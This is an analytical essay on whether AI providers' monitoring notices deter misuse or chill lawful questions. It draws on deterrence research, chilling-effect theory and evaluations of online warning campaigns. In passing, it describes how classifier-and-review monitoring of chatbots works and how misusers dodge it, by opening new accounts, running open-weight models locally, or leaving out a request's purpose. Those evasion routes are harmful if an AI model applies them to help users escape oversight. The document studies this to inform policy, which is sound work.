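# Does Knowing That AI Use Is Monitored Deter Misuse or Chill Legitimate Use?

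## What AI providers watch, and two ways a user may react

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of what people type, and they use software and staff to search those records for signs of harm. Most disclose this in their terms or privacy policies, and some add that they may pass a conversation to the police. Monitoring helps a company find misuse after it has happened, and knowing about it can also change what people are willing to type in the first place. Criminologists call this deterrence when someone gives up an offence because they expect detection or punishment. If someone instead gives up a lawful act because they fear the consequences of surveillance, lawyers and communication researchers call it a chilling effect. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that measures either effect of a monitoring notice on an AI service. The evidence comes from neighbouring fields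 such as policing, online warning messages and web searches, and it applies to chatbots only as far as the people and risks are similar.

Two hypothetical users read the same monitoring notice, a provider's general public statement that it logs, scans or reviews use. This one warns that staff may read conversations and report some of them to the police. One reader is a mother who has found extremist symbols in her son's notebook and wants to know what they mean and how recruiters approach boys his age. The other is a man who wants convincing messages for defrauding pensioners. Software that looks for extremist talk may well rate her lawful question as worse than his unlawful request.

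### From the log to the police

The details vary by provider and change often, but the steps follow a common order. The service first stores prompts and replies with information that identifies the account, such as an email address, a payment card or a network address. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, then scores messages for subjects such as threats, weapons or fraud. If the score is high enough, the system flags the conversation as a possible violation. The company's engineers set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraudsters but also produces more false positives, which are flags on lawful conversations, such as those of worried mothers.

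Employees or contractors then read some of the flagged conversations and judge whether the software was right. If they find a violation, the company may warn the user, withdraw certain features or close the account. In a small share of cases it makes a police referral, meaning it chooses to report the user to law enforcement.

A court can order a provider to hand over stored records whether or not a classifier flagged them. So the mother may be sure that no reviewer would object to her question and still have reason to be cautious, for example if she expects a custody dispute.

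Only some of the cases at each step reach the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier flags half of all fraudulent conversations, reviewers read 40 per cent of those, and they close the account in 80 per cent of the cases they read. If one closure in twenty leads to a police referral, a fraudulent conversation has a 16 per cent chance of leading to account closure and a 0.8 per cent chance of leading to a police referral.

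### What users believe about the chain

Neither user knows these figures. What each decides before typing depends on perceived certainty, which is how likely that person thinks detection is, whatever the true likelihood. Odermatt et al. (2025) make the same distinction in their work on dataveillance, the automated, continuous collection and analysis of people's digital traces by companies or states. They treat the sense of dataveillance as subjective and hold that it requires no evidence of actual dataveillance.

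A company could therefore scan every message and deter nobody, because nobody has read its notice. A newspaper story about a rival could discourage people from asking lawful questions of a company that scans almost nothing. A change of practice that no one hears about should not change how people behave beforehand.

Enforcement does affect how likely people think they are to be caught. Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), cite two studies in which people who had been arrested raised their estimate of the chance of arrest. Closing a user's account may have the same effect, at least on that user.

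### Deterrence and its decision rule

Deterrence theory goes back to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who held that punishment discourages crime through its severity, certainty and speed. Certainty of punishment depends on the chances that an offender is caught, charged, convicted and given a particular sentence. Reviews by Nagin and several co-authors concluded that the evidence of deterrence is strongest for certainty, but that it concerns the chance of being caught almost exclusively.

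Applying that result to chatbots requires deciding what counts as apprehension. Neither an unread flag nor a closed account means that the person has been caught. The nearest equivalent to an arrest is when someone who can impose a real penalty connects the conversation to a named person, and a user with a disposable email address may think that unlikely.

Nagin and colleagues write the offender's choice as an inequality. He acts if

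G − (p × s × S) − C > K

G is the gain a person expects, including any thrill. The chance of being caught is p, the chance of a sanction once caught is s, and S is the harm the person expects from formal and informal sanctions. C covers harms unrelated to the risk of sanction, such as shame or a victim who fights back. K is the smallest net gain for which the person will act, and it is higher for people with better legal alternatives. In its simplest form, the rule is that a person acts if the expected benefit exceeds the perceived chance of detection times the harm they expect from it.

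Solving for p gives the highest risk he will accept:

p* = (G − C − K) / (s × S)

Suppose the fraudster expects £5,000 from his messages, net of other costs, and believes detection would cost him the equivalent of £50,000 because a prosecution would follow. His threshold is then 10 per cent, so a notice that raises his estimate of the chance of detection from 1 to 5 per cent will not change his conduct. If he instead believes the worst outcome is a closed account, which he can replace for £20, the formula gives 250. No probability exceeds one, so with a consequence that small, even certain detection would not stop him.

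The formula also doesn't explain why, according to the evidence, certainty of detection deters better than severity. Doubling the chance of detection has exactly the same effect on the calculation as doubling the severity of the consequences. Real offenders evidently don't multiply the two, and Nagin and colleagues use "rational" loosely, to mean consciously weighing benefits and costs under the constraints of the situation.

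Offenders also differ in the risk they will accept, and opportunities differ in the risk they carry. Nagin and colleagues therefore conclude that measures that raise risk slightly everywhere, such as random patrol, have much of their effect on opportunities that offenders already avoided, while the risk of many tempting ones stays too low to deter them. As a better use of effort, they give the example of a shop that cashes pay cheques beside a narrow alley, where robbers wait in the evening for customers to come out. An officer on foot at that hour can make this spot too risky. A monitoring notice resembles random patrol because it reaches everyone, whatever they ask. A point-of-use warning, shown when a particular request looks suspicious, resembles the officer by the alley. This is only an analogy, since the model is theoretical and Nagin and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate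 its parameters from data.

Offenders may respond to monitoring with displacement, which means moving the same act to another place, account, tool or time to avoid detection. This is easy for a fraudster. He can open a second account, try a different company, or download an open-weight model, whose files are public, and run it on his own computer, where no provider keeps a log. Displacement fits the rule because he weighs the risk against how much more he gains from this service than from the next best one. If the next best is nearly as good, a small rise in risk will send him there. Whether the move counts as a success for monitoring depends on how much worse the other tool is at writing his messages.

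Offenders can also keep using the service and adapt. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when perceived risk leads someone to offend less, more briefly or more cautiously without stopping. The fraudster might ask for a polite letter from a bank without mentioning that he is targeting pensioners. This lowers his chance of being flagged, but the letter may be less useful because his request left out its purpose.

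### The same rule for a lawful user

The inequality also applies to legal acts. For the mother, p is the chance that somebody misjudges her, and the cost is whatever she imagines would follow, such as police at the door, a call from social workers or her son's name in a file. Her benefit from asking is small, because a search engine, a library or a helpline could supply most of the answer. If the cost is £10,000 and the benefit is £20, her threshold is 0.2 per cent, or one chance in five hundred.

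If the notice persuades both users that the risk is 1 per cent, the misuser expects to lose £500 against a gain of £5,000, so he carries on. The legitimate user expects to lose £100 against a gain of £20, so she stops. To deter him but not her, the notice must leave him believing the risk is above 10 per cent and her believing it is below 0.2 per cent, which is less than a fiftieth of his estimate.

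A mother using a chatbot knows that she means no harm, and many people with a clear conscience will assume they face no risk. But she does not know whether the software can tell a worried parent from a recruit. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer made the equivalent point about free speech in 1978, and *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) describes his account of chilling as still the leading one. Schauer's speaker knows that what he wants to say is lawful, but also that courts make mistakes and that a defence costs money. If he is rational, he must allow for the possibility of a wrong verdict. In the chatbot case, the classifier and the reviewer take the place of the court, and the mother cannot see the rules they apply.

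The figures are invented, and other figures can reverse the result. Someone in a crisis may value an answer far above any risk, and will ask. A schoolboy considering a threatening message as a joke gains almost nothing from it and has a lot to lose, so a mild notice may be enough to deter him. The rule separates people by how much the request matters to them. It separates the innocent from the guilty only to the extent that the request matters less to the guilty. This is a concern because a single lawful question is so often easy to drop.

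### Rival accounts of why lawful people hold back

Schauer treated the chilling effect as a matter of decision theory, in which people fear legal harm and calculate whether to risk it. On that view, a monitoring notice should chill users who ask questions near a legal line, know enough about the law to worry, and have a job or a family to lose. A clear statement of what the company will never report should bring many of them back. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued that people may also fear exposure, blackmail or being put on a watch list. Users with these fears could avoid asking about an illness or an affair, even though the question is legal. For them, promises about confidentiality and deletion would matter more than the rules on police referral.

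Penney thinks that both accounts rest on bad psychology. He cites many experiments in which people do not weigh costs and benefits as the theory requires, evidence that people seldom know the relevant law, and a review that puts the effects of deterrence at "modest to negligible". His position is closer to that of Nagin and colleagues than it looks. Most of the work he cites concerns the threat of legal punishment in general, whereas the evidence for deterrence in Nagin's reviews concerns the chance of capture. Penney also accepts that deterrence can work where enforcement is intense, prompt and likely.

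He also objects that people hold back even when they have no legal harm to fear. After the Snowden revelations of 2013 about American government surveillance, readers turned away from Wikipedia articles on terrorism, although reading them was lawful and the press reported no arrests for it. He concedes that the fear of being put on a watch list, which Solove describes, explains this well. To show that people also hold back for reasons other than fear of privacy harm, he cites the "watching eye" experiments, in which a picture of eyes makes people follow social conventions more closely, even when they know that no one is looking. This evidence is weaker. Two meta-analyses found that such pictures do not make people more generous, though other reviews support an effect on antisocial behaviour. A picture of eyes is also very different from a company that stores transcripts.

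Penney attributes chilling effects to conformity rather than fear. He argues that surveillance and vague rules leave people unsure how to act, so they do what they think others would do. He cites a classic experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. In a dark room a fixed point of light seems to move, and people who watched it alone gave widely different estimates of the distance. When they gave their answers aloud in groups of three, their estimates converged, and they kept to the group's figure when they were later alone again. That persistence matters for chatbots because a chatbot user has no group to listen to and must rely on norms she has already learned.

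A conforming user often does something else instead of falling silent. The mother might ask how to talk to a teenager about politics, which seems a normal question, and learn nothing about the symbols. Penney calls this the productive side of chilling, and a count of messages could miss it entirely. His theory also points to different people as the most affected, those who believe that their question is unusual or their opinion is in the minority, however small the real danger to them. Figures showing that false positives are rare should do little to reassure them. A fraudster whose friends are all fraudsters also has a norm to conform to, but that norm favors fraud.

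Penney adds that chilling grows as the threat becomes more personal, and he illustrates this with a "chilling effects curve". The curve is based on survey scenarios with three levels of personalisation: a general statute, surveillance, and a legal threat addressed to the individual. A curve of the type he fitted will pass through any three averages, so its shape provides no information. Chilling may still increase in that order. If it does, a point-of-use warning has a drawback that is missing from the comparison with the officer by the alley, because the message most likely to stop a fraudster is also the one most likely to frighten a mother who receives it by mistake. According to Chen (2026), in *Book review*, Penney's 2025 book lists four causes of chilling: observation, uncertainty, personalisation, and power or authority. A notice that staff "may" review chats and report them contains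 all of these except personalisation.

A third account, from communication research, focuses on the order of events. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) starts from the theory of planned behaviour, a standard psychological model in which attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape conduct. An event such as a data scandal draws a person's attention to surveillance. Her sense of dataveillance rises, and she thinks bad outcomes are more likely. She then views the communication in question less favourably and is less inclined to go through with it. Büchi and his colleagues suppose that a series of such shocks gradually reduces free communication in a society.

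The step about bad outcomes is close to Schauer's calculated fear, but Büchi and colleagues add the role of attention. On their model, monitoring affects people who have been reminded of it, so behaviour should follow the news more closely than company policy. A notice buried in the terms of use should have little effect until a headline brings it to mind. Researchers can test the model by supplying the reminder themselves. Festic, Büchi and colleagues did so by showing participants accounts of dataveillance and then measuring how far they held back from legitimate communication.

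Daoust Braun et al. (2026) cite survey work in which a majority of Swiss internet users say they restrain themselves online at least occasionally. But "at least occasionally" covers a wide range of frequencies, and people who remember holding back may not remember why. Daoust Braun et al. also look for the conditions under which chilling should not appear, and consider the needs and social norms that keep people communicating despite their unease. In the mother's case, the reason could simply be that she has nobody else to ask.

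### Five outcomes that look alike

A would-be offender who reads the notice may abandon the offence, offend less, offend more carefully, or commit the same offence elsewhere. A lawful user who reads it may be chilled, giving up a legitimate use. Either kind of user may also be unaffected, as is anyone who never reads the notice. Lawful users can go elsewhere too. A mother who takes her question to a good helpline loses little, but she loses a lot if she takes it to an extremist forum.

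A provider can't see most of this in its own records. It receives no message from the fraudster who gave up, the fraudster who now runs a model at home, or the mother who closed the chat window, so it can't tell them apart. If flags fall by a third after a company publishes a notice about monitoring, any mixture of the three could explain the drop.

Counting the people it catches will not help the company much either, because deterrence can lower the share of offenders who are caught. In a worked example by Nagin and colleagues, offenders accept any risk of arrest up to 40 per cent, and the police initially clear 30 per cent of crimes, meaning that those crimes end in an arrest. The police then make every opportunity with a risk between 30 and 40 per cent too dangerous to attempt. Crime falls by more than half, but the clearance rate also falls, to 22.5 per cent, because the remaining crimes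 are the hardest to solve. A company that deterred its more catchable offenders would likewise ban a smaller share of those who were left. To tell the five outcomes apart, a researcher needs some evidence of what people do away from the service and some independent sign of whether their purpose was lawful.

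## What police patrols, cameras and online campaigns show about deterrence

Most of what criminologists know about deterrence comes from changes in how police and courts treat robbers, burglars and drug dealers. In *Deterrence*, Nagin sets aside much of the older research on prison because crime rates and punishments influence each other, so a correlation between them can't show which caused the other. He finds five studies convincing. In one, courts threatened people who owed fines with a short, near-certain jail term, and payment rose substantially. In another, Californians one conviction short of a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than comparable people who were two convictions short.

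The other three studies found little or no deterrence. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when the adult courts take over. A survey of young American men found that once they came of age, they put their chance of jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

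Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters few people and possibly nobody. His evidence that certainty deters comes mainly from policing, which varies the chance of capture, so he limits the principle to capture. The US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) summarised his work for policymakers, and its *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) says more bluntly that no evidence shows deterrence grows with the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment. Nagin says the research does not address mandatory jail after capture, which is a safer claim because few people have managed to test it.

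### Being caught has to cost something

This limit matters to a provider whose heaviest penalty is closing an account. It can make detection very likely, but the studies behind the certainty principle concern arrest, which does harm whatever the court later decides. Friends and family disapprove, and the person may lose their job. These consequences begin with the arrest and depend little on the length of the sentence, which Nagin offers as one reason why certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. An account closure need not have such consequences, because it can stay private.

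The researchers who ran the fines experiment called their result "the miracle of the cells". Nagin reads the name as a reminder that certainty deters only when the consequence is unpleasant. The consequence need not be harsh, but losing an account that a fraudster can replace for £20 is probably not unpleasant enough. So the research on certainty gives a provider no reason to expect near-certain bans to deter. It gives somewhat more reason where the ban hurts, for instance when an employer supplies the account and will learn why it was closed, or where the user believes that the provider will go to the police.

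### Patrols

Police officers can deter crime by catching people afterward or by standing where the crime would have happened. Nagin calls officers in the first role apprehension agents and in the second sentinels. There is little evidence that apprehension agents deter. Faster responses to emergency calls, for example, did not lead to more captures, perhaps because most people call well after the offender has left. Nagin regards the sentinel role as the main source of deterrence from policing. That is awkward for AI companies because much of their review and enforcement comes after the user already has an answer, although refusals and on-screen warnings are closer to the sentinel role.

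The best evidence on whether police presence deters crime comes from sudden changes in police numbers that had nothing to do with crime. Between March 2002 and July 2003, the American terrorism alert level rose four times, and Washington sent more officers to the area around the National Mall, about 50% more by anecdotal accounts. Crime there fell. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and robbery and other street crime rose sharply while fraud rose much less. The Danish case is old and extreme, but it is relevant to chatbots because people who ask them for help with scams are attempting fraud, the type of crime that rose less when the police disappeared.

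Patrol experiments allow closer measurement. Crime clusters in a few places. In Minneapolis, 3 per cent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some of these "hot spots", chosen at random, and total crime calls there fell by 6 to 13 per cent relative to the others in the experiment. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 such studies, 27 of them randomised, containing 78 separate tests. Sixty-two tests showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The review's search ended in February 2017, but the College of Policing's *Hot spots policing* guidance for British forces still relied on it in July 2026.

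How large the average effect is depends on the yardstick. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, argue that the usual one, which divides the difference between groups by its standard deviation, misleads when the data are counts of crimes at places of very different sizes. They prefer a ratio:

(crime before, patrolled places × crime after, comparison places) ÷ (crime after, patrolled places × crime before, comparison places)

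Suppose crime falls from 100 to 80 incidents where police patrol and from 100 to 95 elsewhere. The ratio is (100 × 95) ÷ (80 × 100), or 1.19, so the patrolled places had about 16 per cent less crime than if they had followed the same trend as the others. Braga and Weisburd found the same average reduction across 53 studies. The older measure gave 8.1 per cent for those studies.

The higher figure needs some caution because it pools randomised trials with weaker designs. On the older measure, the 2019 review found an effect of 0.171 standard deviations in the non-randomised studies and 0.109 in the randomised ones. Another team applied stricter criteria to the randomised trials and got about 0.05. Patrols seem to reduce crime at hot spots, but the effect is probably modest, and better studies tend to find a smaller one.

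Deterrence also doesn't explain the whole effect. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024) reviewed 56 studies of a related approach, in which police address problems such as public drinking and derelict buildings. It found the strongest results where officers worked with residents to change the conditions at a place. Clearing a derelict house used for drug dealing removes an opportunity for crime, even if it frightens no one. The equivalent for an AI company is a model that does not produce a fraudulent letter, whatever the user believes about monitoring.

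Critics of hot-spot policing long predicted that it would push crime into nearby streets. Evaluators knew where to look, so they counted crime in the streets around each hot spot. On average it fell there too, although a few studies did find some displacement. One likely reason is that many opportunities for crime depend on a particular place, such as a bar at closing time. A request to a chatbot doesn't depend on a place in this way, and users can always turn to another AI model. The reassuring result on displacement is therefore among the least transferable to AI in this literature.

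### Cameras, watched and unwatched

Cameras are a closer match to AI monitoring, because a camera can record without anyone watching. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations that compared areas with and without cameras, before and after installation. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* summary puts the overall reduction in crime at 13 per cent. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, used a different method to convert the same result into a percentage and got 10.1 per cent. Crime fell by 37 per cent in car parks, but cameras had no significant overall effect in town centres, or on violence anywhere.

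In 54 evaluations, staff watched the camera footage live. These schemes had a relative effect of 1.17 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.27), which corresponds to about 15 per cent less crime. Passive schemes, which only stored recordings for later, had a relative effect of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.08), so they may not have reduced crime. The difference between the two types is statistically significant.

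The gap between live and passive cameras may not carry over to their closest AI equivalents, a classifier with prompt human review and a log that nobody opens until a complaint arrives. Cities were not assigned to live or passive monitoring at random, and the details that Gaffney and colleagues report suggest another explanation for the gap. All of the British evaluations that specified the type of monitoring had live monitoring, and they made up 30 of the 54 evaluations that did. British schemes did better in general, with a relative effect of 1.26, and they often came with other measures. Across all countries, cameras installed with several other measures, such as better lighting or security guards, had an effect of 1.51, against 1.08 for cameras alone, which was not quite significant. Live monitoring probably does help, but it is unclear how much of the gap it explains, as opposed to the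 country or the other measures.

Monitoring also achieves little if nobody can act on it. An evaluation of 13 English camera schemes, summarised by Gaffney and colleagues, found that operators in some control rooms who saw crimes in progress could only ring the public emergency number, where their calls had no priority. A company whose classifier detects misuse well but whose review team is overworked has a similar problem.

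The people watching don't have to be police, though. The most recent review compared in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* found the largest reductions in crime where security personnel operated the cameras. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder* found that San Francisco intersections with civilian safety workers had 1.81 fewer reported incidents a month than comparable ones, though the uncertainty ranged from 0.21 to 3.41. Private staff can evidently have some effect, at least when people can see them and they can call the police.

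Fourteen of the camera evaluations covered cameras announced by signs or flashing lights, the closest this literature comes to a monitoring notice, but Gaffney and colleagues give no separate result for them. The College of Policing lists several ways cameras might work, including by raising the perceived risk of capture, but says the researchers tested none of them.

The two summaries also differ on how far to trust the underlying review. The College of Policing rates its evidence as very strong, while Gaffney and colleagues rate the same review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because Piza and colleagues did not assess the risk of bias in each study. Results also varied widely between schemes, so the 13 per cent average is a poor guide to the effect of a new camera.

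### Surveys of perceived risk

Patrol and camera studies measure how crime changes with surveillance, but not whether people decide against an offence because they come to believe they are likely to be caught. A monitoring notice can influence only that belief and the decision that follows, which researchers have tried to observe by asking people.

In early surveys, researchers asked students how likely they would be to get caught for offences such as shoplifting or smoking marijuana, and how often they had committed them in the past year. Students who thought they would probably be caught reported less offending, and the correlation was moderate. But a student's current belief can't have prevented offences from the past year. Offending may well have shaped the belief instead, because someone who has shoplifted ten times without being caught has learned that shops rarely catch anyone. Criminologists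 call this the experiential effect.

Panel studies deal with the problem by measuring people's perceived risk in one interview and counting the offences they commit before the next. The criminologist Raymond Paternoster reviewed both types of research in 1987 and found that the moderate effect largely disappeared in panel studies, particularly those that also allowed for people's moral views and their friends' behaviour. He suspected that much of what earlier researchers had called deterrence was the effect of past offending on how people perceived risk.

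The same problem arises in surveys of chatbot users. If people who have asked for phishing emails think monitoring is lax, they may think so because they asked and nothing happened, so a company could not conclude from the survey that stricter notices would have stopped them.

Other criminologists objected that when panel interviews are a year apart, a person's recorded belief about the risk of being caught may be out of date by the time they have an opportunity to offend. Some therefore used written scenarios, which described a particular offence in a particular setting and asked respondents, in the same sitting, how likely they would be to get caught and how likely they would be to go ahead. Higher perceived risk again went with lower willingness to offend. Nagin counts this work as support for deterrence, and notes that it concerns reported or intended offending. Scenarios avoid the timing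 problem, but respondents are describing what they would do in an imaginary situation, with nothing at stake.

Later panel research again found some deterrent effect. Ross Matsueda and colleagues followed young people in Denver and reported in 2006 that perceived risk of arrest predicted theft and violence, as did the excitement and status they expected from offending. They also found that young people revise their estimate of the risk depending on whether they and their friends are arrested for the offences they commit. Perceived risk of arrest seems to deter some people, but less than the early surveys implied.

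Gary Kleck and colleagues (2005) interviewed residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and compared their beliefs about arrest and punishment with the actual rates in their county. They found essentially no relationship. This is a serious objection to any policy that raises the actual risk of arrest or punishment and waits for people to notice.

This is more consistent with the patrol experiments than it seems. Hardly anyone can observe a county's arrest rate, but a person about to rob someone can see a police car. People may judge their risk by what they can see at the time, and not by statistics at all. A paragraph in a privacy policy seems more like the arrest rate than the police car, but that is an empirical question.

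### Adverts and takedowns against attack-for-hire sites

The police campaign most like a monitoring notice ran on Google. A "booter" is a website that, for perhaps $10 to $20 a month, floods a chosen target with traffic until it goes offline. Many customers are young gamers who want to disconnect an opponent, and many believe that this is legal or nearly so. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts told them that such attacks are illegal.

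Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured what happened next by counting attacks with honeypots, fake computers that researchers set up to observe people who try to misuse them. Booter operators mistook these machines for badly configured servers and bounced traffic off them, which revealed each victim's address. The study used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in a measure before and after a sudden event.

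During 2017, attacks were growing with a slope of 3.2 for British victims and 5.3 for American victims. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. If British growth had sped up in the same proportion as American growth, its slope would have been about 4.1. Attacks on British victims stayed flat until August, two months after the adverts ended, then jumped and began to grow again.

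This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the American figures show roughly what to expect without adverts. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland also kept growing until at least April 2018. The other obvious explanations are weak. A British court sentenced a teenager over a large booter called vDOS in the same week of December, but attacks then dipped for only three weeks. Police also closed a big booter, Webstresser, in April 2018, but this had little measurable effect on attacks against British victims.

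Still, the comparison involves one campaign in one country. The honeypots also record the victim's location, not the attacker's, so Collier and colleagues have to assume that attackers mostly pick targets in their own country. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that later adverts in other European countries had mixed, short-term effects.

It is also unclear how the adverts changed people's thinking. Collier and colleagues doubt that they worked by classical deterrence, in which an offender recalculates the risk. They think the adverts undermined booter users' claims to each other that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, which put off newcomers but not regular customers. That would fit the number of attacks, which stopped growing but did not collapse. However, the adverts appeared only to people who had just typed a suspicious search, so they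 may have deterred people by making them feel noticed. The data can't show which explanation is right. If Collier and colleagues are right, a provider might prevent more misuse by stating plainly that a request is illegal than by stating that it keeps logs.

Collier and colleagues also looked for the effects of police and court action. Their model predicted weekly attacks from the season and the general trend. They found five periods, each matching a known event, when the actual number fell significantly below the prediction.

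| Event | Attacks in all countries | Attacks on UK victims |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | −30% for 13 weeks | −48% for 15 weeks |
| Sentencing over vDOS (December 2017) | −24% for 3 weeks | −20% for 3 weeks |
| Webstresser taken down (April 2018) | −21% for 3 weeks | −10%, not significant |
| Sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and related actions (October 2018) | −40% for 8 weeks | −27% for 2 weeks |
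| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | −32% for 10 weeks | −27% for 9 weeks |

Attacks on British victims fell for two or three weeks after each of the two court cases. The worldwide figures did not visibly dip after other cases, including that of a British teenager sentenced in April 2017 to two years for running a booter and launching 594 attacks himself. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about sentences has no consistent effect, which agrees with the research on severity of punishment.

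The longer effects are less certain than the table suggests. Choosing the windows after seeing when attacks fell makes it easier to find an event that fits, and a long window can include more than one event. The 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section include a week in December 2016 when police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in an action against booter users. Those arrests may have caused some of the drop in attacks over the 13 weeks.

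Displacement is clear in this market. Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation, which began in December 2022 when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then in business. More than half of the seized sites came back, after a median of one day. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, and all of them returned, after a median of two days. But the returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than before.

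Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the drop lasted six weeks at most. Attacks recovered but the old brands did not, so either the lost visitors had found other suppliers or the remaining customers attacked more.

The NCA had set up fake booters to catch customers who moved to other sites. Those who registered received a warning, and officers visited a few of them in person. In March 2023 the agency announced that these sites existed, so any booter might now be a police trap. Vu and colleagues found in underground forums and chat channels that users felt less safe and some operators quit, but attack numbers recovered. Like the young men who saw a higher risk of jail at 18, these customers seem to have changed their estimate of the risk more than their behavior.

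Moving takes some effort. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The site lost most of those customers over a modest inconvenience, though some may have gone to a competitor.

The same data contain an example of displacement that looked like deterrence. After the December 2018 seizures, the attacks recorded by honeypots levelled off, but the running totals that booters publish on their own websites went on rising from March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe that booters had moved to a type of attack that sends traffic directly from hijacked machines and never touches a honeypot. Anyone with only the honeypot data would have credited the police with a lasting effect. An AI company that counts only flags on its own service could make the same mistake,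 because it would not see misuse that moved elsewhere.

### Warnings on Pornhub

The last campaign targeted people searching for sexual images of children. From February 2021, Pornhub showed a warning in the UK whenever someone entered a search term that its owner, Aylo, associated with such material. The warning said that the material is illegal and directed users to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. In March 2022, Pornhub began showing a scripted chatbot alongside the warning, which offered help through buttons and prepared answers. The campaign warned people at the moment they searched and made no general announcement about monitoring.

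Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, evaluated the project for the organisations that ran it. The share of all UK searches that triggered the warning fell over the study period. It averaged 0.101 per cent in July 2021, with the warning alone, and 0.080 per cent in July 2022, with the chatbot added. When the chatbot was off for four weeks in July and early August 2023, the July figure rose to 0.088 per cent. Scanlan and colleagues see a clear deterrent effect, and the comparison between periods with and without the chatbot favours the chatbot.

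That comparison is weaker than it looks because the wording of the warning had changed in both May and June 2023, so July 2023 differs from July 2022 in two ways. The data on the warning itself begin in July 2021, nearly five months after it first appeared, so nobody can say whether such searches were already falling before then. Searches from a country where Pornhub showed no message would have provided a comparison like the American line in the booter study. A randomised design, which researchers have used for other online warnings, would have been better still.

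The headline totals also don't add up, because they use two different counts of the chatbot period. Scanlan and colleagues report 4.4 million warnings over the project, but the 2.2 million warnings before the chatbot arrived and the 2.8 million displays of the chatbot come to about 5 million. According to a footnote, the total of 4,400,960 combines the 2,208,864 earlier warnings with Aylo's count of 2,192,096 for the chatbot period. The 2.8 million is a count of the same period by the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that operated the chatbot. Aylo may have counted users while the foundation counted sessions.

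Neither figure is reliable. A third source, Aylo's export of individual sessions, shows 2,787,094 displays in the twelve months to April 2023, more than the foundation counted over a longer period. The highest daily figure in the evaluation is 7,044 users, and a year at that rate would total only 2.57 million, so the figures can't all measure the same thing. The count for the months before the chatbot is also incomplete. The evidence supports no estimate more precise than several million warnings, and nobody knows how many people saw them.

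The most encouraging result is uncertain because it counts sessions rather than people. Of the 2.18 million sessions with at least one warning, almost 82 per cent had only one, and Scanlan and colleagues call these the "desist" group. But sessions are tracked by browser cookie, so someone who clears the browser or uses private mode starts a new one each time. One man who searched on twenty evenings could therefore appear as twenty people who gave up after a single warning. The group's definition also partly determines the result, since anyone whose second search triggered a warning moved out of it. Some of the trigger terms are ambiguous too, so the group may include people who never wanted such material and had no reason to repeat the search.

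By contrast, the warnings seemed to make no difference in 5,637 sessions. Very few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, and the helpline traced 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, to the project.

People who began their visit with a forbidden search usually stayed after seeing the warning. They searched far less than other users who received a warning, but watched about as many videos. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that they either settled for legal material or stopped using the search box and browsed in other ways. It is unknown what any of them did on other sites or on the dark web, and the researchers say this needs further research.

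How much a warning prevents depends on whether the missing searches stopped or moved to another site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning cuts forbidden searches on Pornhub from 1,000 a day to 800. If the 200 missing searches no longer happen anywhere, the warning has prevented a fifth of the original 1,000. If 150 of them now take place on a site that shows no warnings, it has prevented only a twentieth. Aylo's records would look the same in both cases, but in the second, some of the people who moved may find worse material than they would have found on Pornhub.

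## Randomised trials of warnings shown to would-be offenders online

The Pornhub evaluation could only compare one period with another. In a randomised trial, chance decides who sees a warning, so those who see it and those who don't should otherwise be alike on average. A difference in what they do next then probably comes from the warning. Researchers in Australia have run such trials on men who clicked on an advert for dubious pornography, and many of those who saw a warning turned back. Researchers in the United States warned intruders who had broken into computers. Most carried on, though for less time.

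### A bodybuilding site with a trap

*Creating Honeypots to Prevent Online Child Exploitation* (Scanlan, Watters and colleagues, 2022) describes a honeypot website that Australian researchers used to observe men who did not know they were being studied. A marketing company made a working fitness site, which the researchers call GetFit, with articles on muscle, diet and sport. Adverts on social networks brought in young Australian men. Among the site's adverts for supplements, the team placed one for a pornography site that did not exist.

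In the first version, the advert offered "barely legal" pornography, in which adult actresses play girls who look under age. The team used this lawful, easily found material as a stand-in for child abuse material, which they could not legally or ethically pretend to offer.

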